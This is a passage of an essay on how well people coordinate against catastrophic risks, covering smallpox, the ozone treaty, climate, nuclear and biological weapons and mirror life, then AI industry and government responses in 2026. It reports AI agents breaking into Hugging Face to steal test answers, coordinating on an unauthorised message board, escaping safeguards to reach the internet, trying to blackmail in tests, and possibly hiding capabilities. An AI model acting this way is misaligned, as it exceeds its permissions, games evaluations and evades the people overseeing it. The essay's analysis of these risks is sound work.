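| **Mirror life** | Probably not | None | No | Every capable laboratory | Some lost research | Nobody has made any |

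Governments did best in the first two cases, where they could see the damage and try again after a setback. Their record is more mixed on the last three, which are closer to problems that allow no second chance.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1958, when the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, persuaded the World Health Organization to try to eradicate it. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the American think tank CSIS, both superpowers stood to gain at home. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still arrived from India and Pakistan. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year to protect its own people with a vaccine that could have severe side effects. It eventually contributed $32 million to the global campaign, about two years' worth of that spending.

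Barrett explains the success by the payoffs. The lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) set out the model from his 2016 paper of the same name. Suppose a country gets 3 if it lives with the disease, and only 2 if it pays to eliminate it at home while other countries still have it. If every country eliminates the disease, they can all stop vaccinating, and each gets 5. A country that holds out while all the others eliminate the disease gets 3 instead of 5, because the disease survives there. No country can free ride, so the game is a stag hunt, and governments mainly need to convince one another that they will eliminate the disease.

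Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. The others should have been glad to pay, since the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, but raising the money was difficult and the campaign "very nearly failed". War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, reports that the eradication plan passed by the narrowest margin in WHO history. The WHO's head expected it to fail and insisted on an American director so that the United States would take the blame.

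The smallpox campaign could also survive mistakes. When some of the 1.4 billion Soviet vaccine doses proved ineffective, the campaign's director, Donald Henderson, quietly raised the problem with his Soviet counterparts, and they resolved it. Of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, CSIS counts only this one as a success so far. The polio campaign, which began in 1988 and was meant to finish by 2000, had cost more than $18 billion without eradicating the disease. A record of one success in seven, though respectable when people can keep trying, would be terrible if each failure were final.

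### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light. CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer for everyone, so each country could benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

A treaty without penalties achieves little in such cases, as another model in the slides on Barrett's paper shows. In the earlier example, ten countries could each pay 20 towards a safeguard, and each payment is worth 10 to every country. Suppose some of them sign a treaty and then do whatever is best for the members as a group. Two members would gain nothing, since each would pay 20 and get 20 back. Three members would each get 30 back, so they would pay. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop paying. But a fourth country already gets 30 without paying, and would gain only 20 after paying if it joined. The treaty therefore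 has three members and seven free riders, and achieves a total gain of 240 out of a possible 800.

A treaty like this attracts more members only when there is less to gain. If each payment were worth just 3 to every country, the treaty would need seven members to make paying worthwhile. It would then achieve most of the possible gain, but only 70 out of 100.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed the payoffs by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. Suppose that, in the original example, a country loses 3 for every country it can no longer trade with. If six of the other nine have joined, a country that joins pays a net 10 and loses 9 in trade with the three outsiders, for a total of 19. Staying out loses it 18 in trade with the six members, so it stays out. If seven have joined, joining costs 16 and staying out costs 21. Past that tipping point, every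 remaining country wants to join. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on sustainability policy, partly credits the threat of trade restrictions for the treaty's success.

The ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but that game also had a bad equilibrium, in which nobody joined. The negotiators guarded against this by having the treaty take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first countries to sign risked little.

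Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, and it took effect in January 1989 (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024, *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*). *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries signed first and every member of the United Nations later ratified the treaty. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

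The trade ban may have mattered less than it does in the model. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several things that made the problem unusually easy. People understood the threat of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and industry had reasonable substitutes. Most countries expected to gain more than they spent, and some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone, so they had little temptation to free ride. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues also credit the treaty's fairness and flexibility. Poorer countries, for example, got extra time and money to comply.

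Advanced AI has few of these advantages. Experts disagree about the danger, and no company has a substitute that would earn the same profits without the risk.

### Climate agreements

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required modest emission cuts from wealthy countries. The United States rejected it, and growth in emerging economies soon outweighed what it achieved. Barrett attributes its failure mainly to the lack of enforcement. The agreements reached at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010 set two degrees of warming as the danger line, but still had no penalties. No one knows exactly where the real thresholds lie, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, this kind of uncertainty was enough to destroy cooperation. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* cites a description of Kyoto as "a largely ineffective treaty" and notes that global emissions rose despite all the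 conferences.

The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders do not get. This would apply the Montreal Protocol's approach of restricting trade with non-members on a much larger scale. Cutting off trade in a few chemicals costs little, but nearly all goods involve some emissions, so penalizing outsiders would cost the club's members more, and the outsiders might retaliate.

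*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) argues that climate change was never a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody acts without an enforceable agreement. Over two decades, many countries, cities and companies cut their emissions, some at considerable expense, with no guarantee that others would follow.

Hale gives three reasons. Cutting emissions often brings private benefits, such as cleaner air, more secure energy supplies or the votes of people who care about the environment. It is also easier for some countries than others. Those with plenty of hydropower, such as Sweden and Costa Rica, found it easy to produce nearly carbon-free electricity. Finally, early action can make later action cheaper and more popular.

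Local benefits and falling costs can together start a chain reaction. Suppose clean power would bring five countries local benefits worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. At first it costs 9 more than coal, so only the first country switches. If each switch lowers the extra cost by 2, the second country then faces an extra cost of 7 and switches too, and so on until all five have switched without a treaty. But if each switch lowers the extra cost by only 0.5, the process stops after the first country.

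The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on such a process, since governments are supposed to raise their pledges every five years. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on pledges and grades gives reason to doubt that this will be enough. But their players bought chips at fixed prices, so the experiment left out the falling costs on which Hale's argument depends. The spread of cheap solar power since 2018 fits his account well.

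Hale's process takes decades, though, during which countries that have yet to join do only gradual damage. If a single latecomer could cause the catastrophe, partial cooperation would give much less protection. Pursuing private benefits can also increase the danger. An AI company gains from making its products reliable, and its safety research can make safety cheaper for its rivals, but the company also gains from moving faster than they do.

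### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for advanced AI. A few rival countries developed a technology that seemed to offer a decisive advantage, and they might not have recovered from its full use.

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

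Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order: countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check whether anyone else was building one. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the American plan that December, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government would have accepted any workable plan.

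Later agreements were narrower. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile numbers in 1972 and later made deep cuts. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and around 12,000 by the mid-2020s. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

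These agreements worked partly because the superpowers dealt with each other repeatedly. Satellites let each side count the other's missile launchers, and either side could build more if it caught the other cheating. But the agreements were never permanent. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension.

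The same decades produced serious false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right: the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches. It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov's superiors would have had to decide on any response, and their ground radar would have shown no missiles. As with other near misses, people can interpret the incident as a lucky escape or as a safeguard that worked.

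The atomic bomb's designers also faced a problem that allowed no second chance. Before the first test in 1945, they considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it could not. This is a rare case of people getting such a question right without trial and error. But the physics was well understood, and a small group inside one secret project could settle the matter without anyone else's agreement. Their laboratory's calculations were not always so reliable. In 1954 it expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because the laboratory had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

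### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The United States lost fairly little by giving it up because it had nuclear weapons, and it did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop biological weapons as a cheap alternative.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

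Secrecy let one party defect for nearly two decades without punishment, which is the danger Fudenberg and Koh describe in their model of AI companies with hidden progress. It also meant that most of the world could not learn from the accident at Sverdlovsk, since people can benefit from a survivable failure only if whoever suffers it admits what happened.

Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to consider compliance again, but the convention still had no inspectors in 2026. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. Checking compliance is harder than counting missiles because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

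### Mirror life

Scientists have been trying to stop mirror life before it causes any harm, so the case is a direct test of whether people can show restraint without first suffering an accident. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which have the same atoms but are mirror images of each other, and ordinary life mostly uses only one form of each (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Researchers study mirror molecules because they might lead to better medicines, and making a complete mirror bacterium would be a much larger step in the same line of research.

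Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells, described this danger in *Science* and urged researchers not to create such organisms. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published in CNRS Le journal by France's national research organisation, reports that the group had 38 members and that the international scientific community has taken up the issue.

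Nobody had created mirror life by late 2026. That November, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimated that scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years, and described the policy discussion as still emerging. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reports that some of the scientists who fear the worst want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Kommersant has also carried the warning to Russian readers, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* ("The danger of mirror life?", 2026).

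The response to mirror life is good evidence that people can take a danger seriously before it has hurt them. Experts identified the problem at least a decade early, and several gave up their own work because of it. But restraint has been easy so far, since no laboratory can yet build a mirror bacterium and no company expects to make a fortune from one. It will be harder once somebody can build one. Ireland writes that preventing mirror life is already proving harder than one might think. Researchers who want to keep studying mirror molecules must decide where to stop, and a single laboratory that disagrees would be enough to create the danger, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

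### Reckless conduct and good results

People can agree on these facts and still draw opposite conclusions. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Shlegeris, 2020) describes two reactions to the history of nuclear weapons. Shlegeris sees many near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. He concludes that people probably can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others observe that no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945, which they see as the best possible result. Shlegeris reports that people who shared his reaction tended to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent, while those with the other reaction tended to put it at 1 to 10 per cent.

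The post is written as a conversation, and Rohin Shah mostly endorsed the optimist's side in the comments. The optimist distrusts dramatic stories about near misses because it is hard to know what happened and someone will always say that a disaster was imminent. The optimist prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many people nuclear weapons would kill in the next fifty years.

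Shlegeris concedes that he would have lost that bet, since he might have put the chance of no nuclear use at only 30 per cent. But he thinks he would have won most bets about how people would behave, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. He suspects the optimist would have put the chance of reckless acts at about 5 per cent when he himself would have put it at 30 per cent.

Suppose the optimist gave a 90 per cent chance to no nuclear use and a 5 per cent chance to a particular reckless act, while the pessimist gave each a 30 per cent chance. If both happened, the pessimist had given the whole record a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is twice the optimist's 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. With three independent reckless acts, the pessimist's probability would be 72 times the optimist's. But reckless acts by the same governments are not independent, so counting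 each one separately exaggerates the pessimist's success.

The optimist could also accept that some people predict recklessness well, but say that they may still be wrong about how often it ends in disaster. Shah argues that the absence of really bad failures so far implies some "filter" that makes them unlikely, even though nobody knows what it is. Petrov's superiors and their radar might have been part of such a filter in 1983.

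People can reasonably infer from a long run of good results that some unknown safeguard exists, but it is hard to rely on. Unless they know why it works, they can't tell whether it will work for a different technology. If nuclear restraint depended on leaders' fear of retaliation, for instance, that fear would not help against an AI system that its developers wrongly believed to be safe.

The two also disagree about whether people do better when more is at stake. The optimist argues that climate change will make the world only a few per cent worse off, so its poor handling is weak evidence of how people would handle greater dangers. Shlegeris replies that politicians do not know this, and that he sees no sign that governments handled nuclear weapons any better than less important problems. He also says that accidents in state bioweapons programmes have killed thousands of people, though the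 best-documented one, at Sverdlovsk, killed far fewer.

The dispute affects estimates of the risk from AI. Shah wrote that he might put the existential risk from AI at about 30 per cent if he came to believe that people had basically never succeeded at this kind of coordination and had just been lucky.

### What survivors can infer

Some of that luck might be invisible, because people can observe only a history they have survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that, because of this observer selection effect, people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

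Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the discussion of Shlegeris's post, with numbers that he says are not his real beliefs. He starts with a 50 per cent chance that humans are relatively competent, and supposes that a dangerous technology has these possible outcomes:

| | Everyone survives | Only 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans are competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
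| **Humans are less competent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Somebody then notices that everyone has survived. How much should that raise their confidence in human competence? Philosophers disagree about the right rule.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. Finnveden imagines many worlds that follow these odds, and takes the group to be everyone alive this year. If humans are competent, the share of people who are still alive is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71, and 98.6 per cent of them (0.70/0.71) live in undamaged worlds. If humans are less competent, 90.9 per cent of survivors do (0.10/0.11). A survivor is likely to see an undamaged world either way, so seeing one raises the chance that humans are competent only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

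Under the self-indication assumption, people also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more people exist. The competent worlds contain 0.71/0.11 times as many living people, which cancels the selection effect. Only the chance that everyone survives then matters, and it is 70 per cent in competent worlds and 10 per cent in the others. This seven-to-one ratio raises the probability of competence to 87.5 per cent.

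Finnveden distrusts the first rule because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of group. With 8 billion people alive now, adding 100 billion people who lived earlier to the group raises the result from 52 per cent to about 87.

Shah makes a different objection. He thinks a nuclear or biological disaster would have been much more likely to kill 10 per cent of people than 90 per cent or more, and such a disaster would leave many witnesses. If a tenth of people die whenever things go wrong in the example, seeing no disaster raises the chance that humans are competent to about 87 per cent, even under the first rule with the narrow group. Selection effects make a large difference only for dangers that kill either nearly everyone or nobody.

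Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the impossibility of observing our own extinction makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He says that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He imagines a long series of generations that each face some chance of a supervolcano eruption, which may or may not be fatal. Given that a generation exists, the record of eruptions will tend to look too peaceful. But its existence is also evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency remains a good guide to the risk.

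Humanity's situation is usually compared to that of a researcher who interviews only people over 100 and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This finding is not evidence about their diet, because the researcher chose only survivors. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be impressive. Thomas thinks humanity's situation is more like this second case.

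Rose (2024) found the paper persuasive in a forum post about it, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One commenter, Trammell, used a simple case to show that the two rules can agree. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent, and the world can last two years at most. Under either rule, anyone alive in the second year should lower the probability they give to the higher risk from 50 to about 36 per cent. Finnveden replied that the rules can again differ slightly if there is more than one inhabited planet, but he doesn't think the effect is ever significant on reasonable assumptions.

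The absence of nuclear war so far is probably evidence that the danger was limited, but not much evidence. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one. A risk of 1 per cent a year would still mean a 63 per cent chance of war over a century.

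### The limits of six cases

Six cases are too few to support a success rate. Someone could argue for optimism by citing smallpox and the ozone layer, or for pessimism by citing climate change and the Soviet germ programme. Because everyone who compares the cases already knows how they ended, explanations can also seem more powerful than they are. Barrett's theory implies that countries should have found it easy to pay for smallpox eradication, but they almost failed to fund it.

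The cases also provide little evidence about failures that allow no second chance. Smallpox and CFCs were never likely to end humanity. Nuclear and biological weapons are the existing dangers closest to a one-shot problem, but surviving both proves very little about how well people handle such problems. If each had independently carried a 50 per cent chance of ruin, humanity would still have survived both one time in four. A misaligned AI system might also deliberately hide its capabilities from the people trying to control it, which no warhead or germ could do.

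## What AI companies and governments have done since 2023

AI is a seventh case. Nobody knows yet how it will end, so people who make predictions about it can't rely on hindsight.

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made one such prediction in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought any warning shot would probably be unclear. AI systems had already tried to escape and to blackmail people, but only in contrived tests and only some of the time, and most people had shrugged it off. They expected that when later systems tried a little harder, it would no longer be news.

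Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people might learn the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so the disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people might fix only that system's faults. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might answer that the world needed better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19. They take no side on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but think the possibility alone should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus experiments, which were still largely unrestricted in 2025.

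They allowed for one exception. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were already prepared to use it for that purpose, just as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001. This exception makes the prediction hard to refute, since a strong response to a small failure could be explained by people having been worried beforehand. But events could still count against the prediction, especially if people took a weak system's failure as a reason to hold back stronger ones.

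### From the pause letter to a break-in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Elon Musk was one of the thousands who signed. No leading company paused, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

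In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, raised a similar concern in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, arguing that those tools didn't exist, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

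The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They explained the lack of restraint in the usual way, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where each hunter needs to know that the others want the stag and that they know he wants it too. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

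In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that they did it to steal the solutions to a test of hacking ability. At first, only one or two agents seemed responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an outside investigation found that about 700 had attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

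The evaluator METR published that investigation on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what the report notes. METR has also called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour.

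Those records would do for AI some of what confidential reporting does for aviation, but the gap between the two fields is still large. Investigators of a major air crash in the United States usually take a year or more, and they can examine parts whose workings engineers understand. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire during a rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, by contrast, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

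### Four rivals agree

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin describes how the warning spread in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. Coxon's former colleague Hubinger publicly supported the warning. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk.

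That weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one behind the attack, could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take control of computers across the whole internet.

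Amodei drew the conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares had thought people might miss. He took a failure by relatively weak systems as a reason to slow the development of stronger ones, and he urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own. His response is evidence against the pessimistic half of their prediction, but weaker evidence than it looks, because he had worried about losing control of AI for years and so may be their exception. Martin also points to other causes of the alarm, including an Anthropic report about people trying to use Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons.

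Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
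- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Amodei's supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

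### What the companies then did

They carried out the first step quickly. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

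Both companies also delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the decision. After training any model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

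These delays are evidence against the claim that no company will slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI had made that claim in a comment on the July statement, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He may still be right about stopping, since both companies only postponed some training. But if they had been sure that restraint was pointless, as the states in Tan's model are, they would have had no reason to postpone any.

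The 14-day wait would probably slow progress only a little. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can't start on the next one until it can use the last one in its research. The wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers can do a lot with older models in those two weeks. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit.

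The other major commitment came through the White House. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA) signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Under the accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these measures limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

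Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

| Commitment | Who can check it | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators inside Anthropic** | METR | Bad publicity |
| **Evaluators inside OpenAI** | METR and three other groups | Bad publicity |
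| **Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait** | The evaluators inside the company | Bad publicity |
| **White House accord** | Company teams, outside auditors and board committees | None in law |
| **Shared limits on capability** | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

Outsiders can now check some of the companies' promises, which they couldn't do a year earlier, but nobody can force the companies to keep them. In the experiments on climate agreements, people who could set their own limits set them too high to matter. AI companies also set their own limits, and they have more money at stake. According to Martin, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, and a delay costs more than signing a statement.

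### Whether progress has slowed

The best public evidence on speed comes from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text they haven't seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number and call it the pretraining loss.

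Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Even if the 14-day wait slowed this trend by the full 10 per cent, the loss would be falling more than six times as fast as before.

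There are less dramatic explanations. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the company was partly catching up, and its progress may slow again once it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the change might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of test data.

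Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the same break. In a note on 5 December, METR tentatively explained the discrepancy by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Other evidence points to faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected.

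None of this evidence shows a slowdown, but it is too early to tell whether the September promises have changed anything. The companies began accelerating seven months before they made those promises, when they had no agreement, and Anthropic's delay had lasted only days when METR published its note. A delay in pretraining would show up in released models months later.

### What a limit would measure

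On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which developers would revise over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already suggested measuring this with perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors where the company stood. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies, rivals can benefit from revealing their progress because hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

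Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own pretraining loss and offering to work on shared measures. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan described it, each company would adopt common limits and cross one only when it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. But he thought pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it, and it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

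Recent history supports the first objection. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit that only just allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more useful.

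Lorica also mentions Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time to find better training methods. They might then move through the next range of capability faster once the limit rose. A limit would still have some use, since safety researchers would have gained the same time, but a year's delay could provide less than a year of extra safety.

Even with a perfect measure of capability, AI companies wouldn't know where the danger begins. When OpenAI published its data, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. In the laboratory games, players could count every chip but mostly failed when they didn't know exactly where catastrophe would strike. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data but still disagreed about how to measure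 progress and when to slow down.

The disagreement also shows how hard it is to tell caution from self-interest. Companies would naturally prefer a limit on whatever their rivals do best. Kaplan's objections seem right, and OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make its proposal, so neither company is obviously negotiating in bad faith. But both could keep making reasonable objections without ever accepting a limit.

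### Washington and Beijing

The US government could make a limit binding on American companies, but it hasn't. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

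A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028. Amodei had expected agents capable of attacking the whole internet to arrive as early as 2027.

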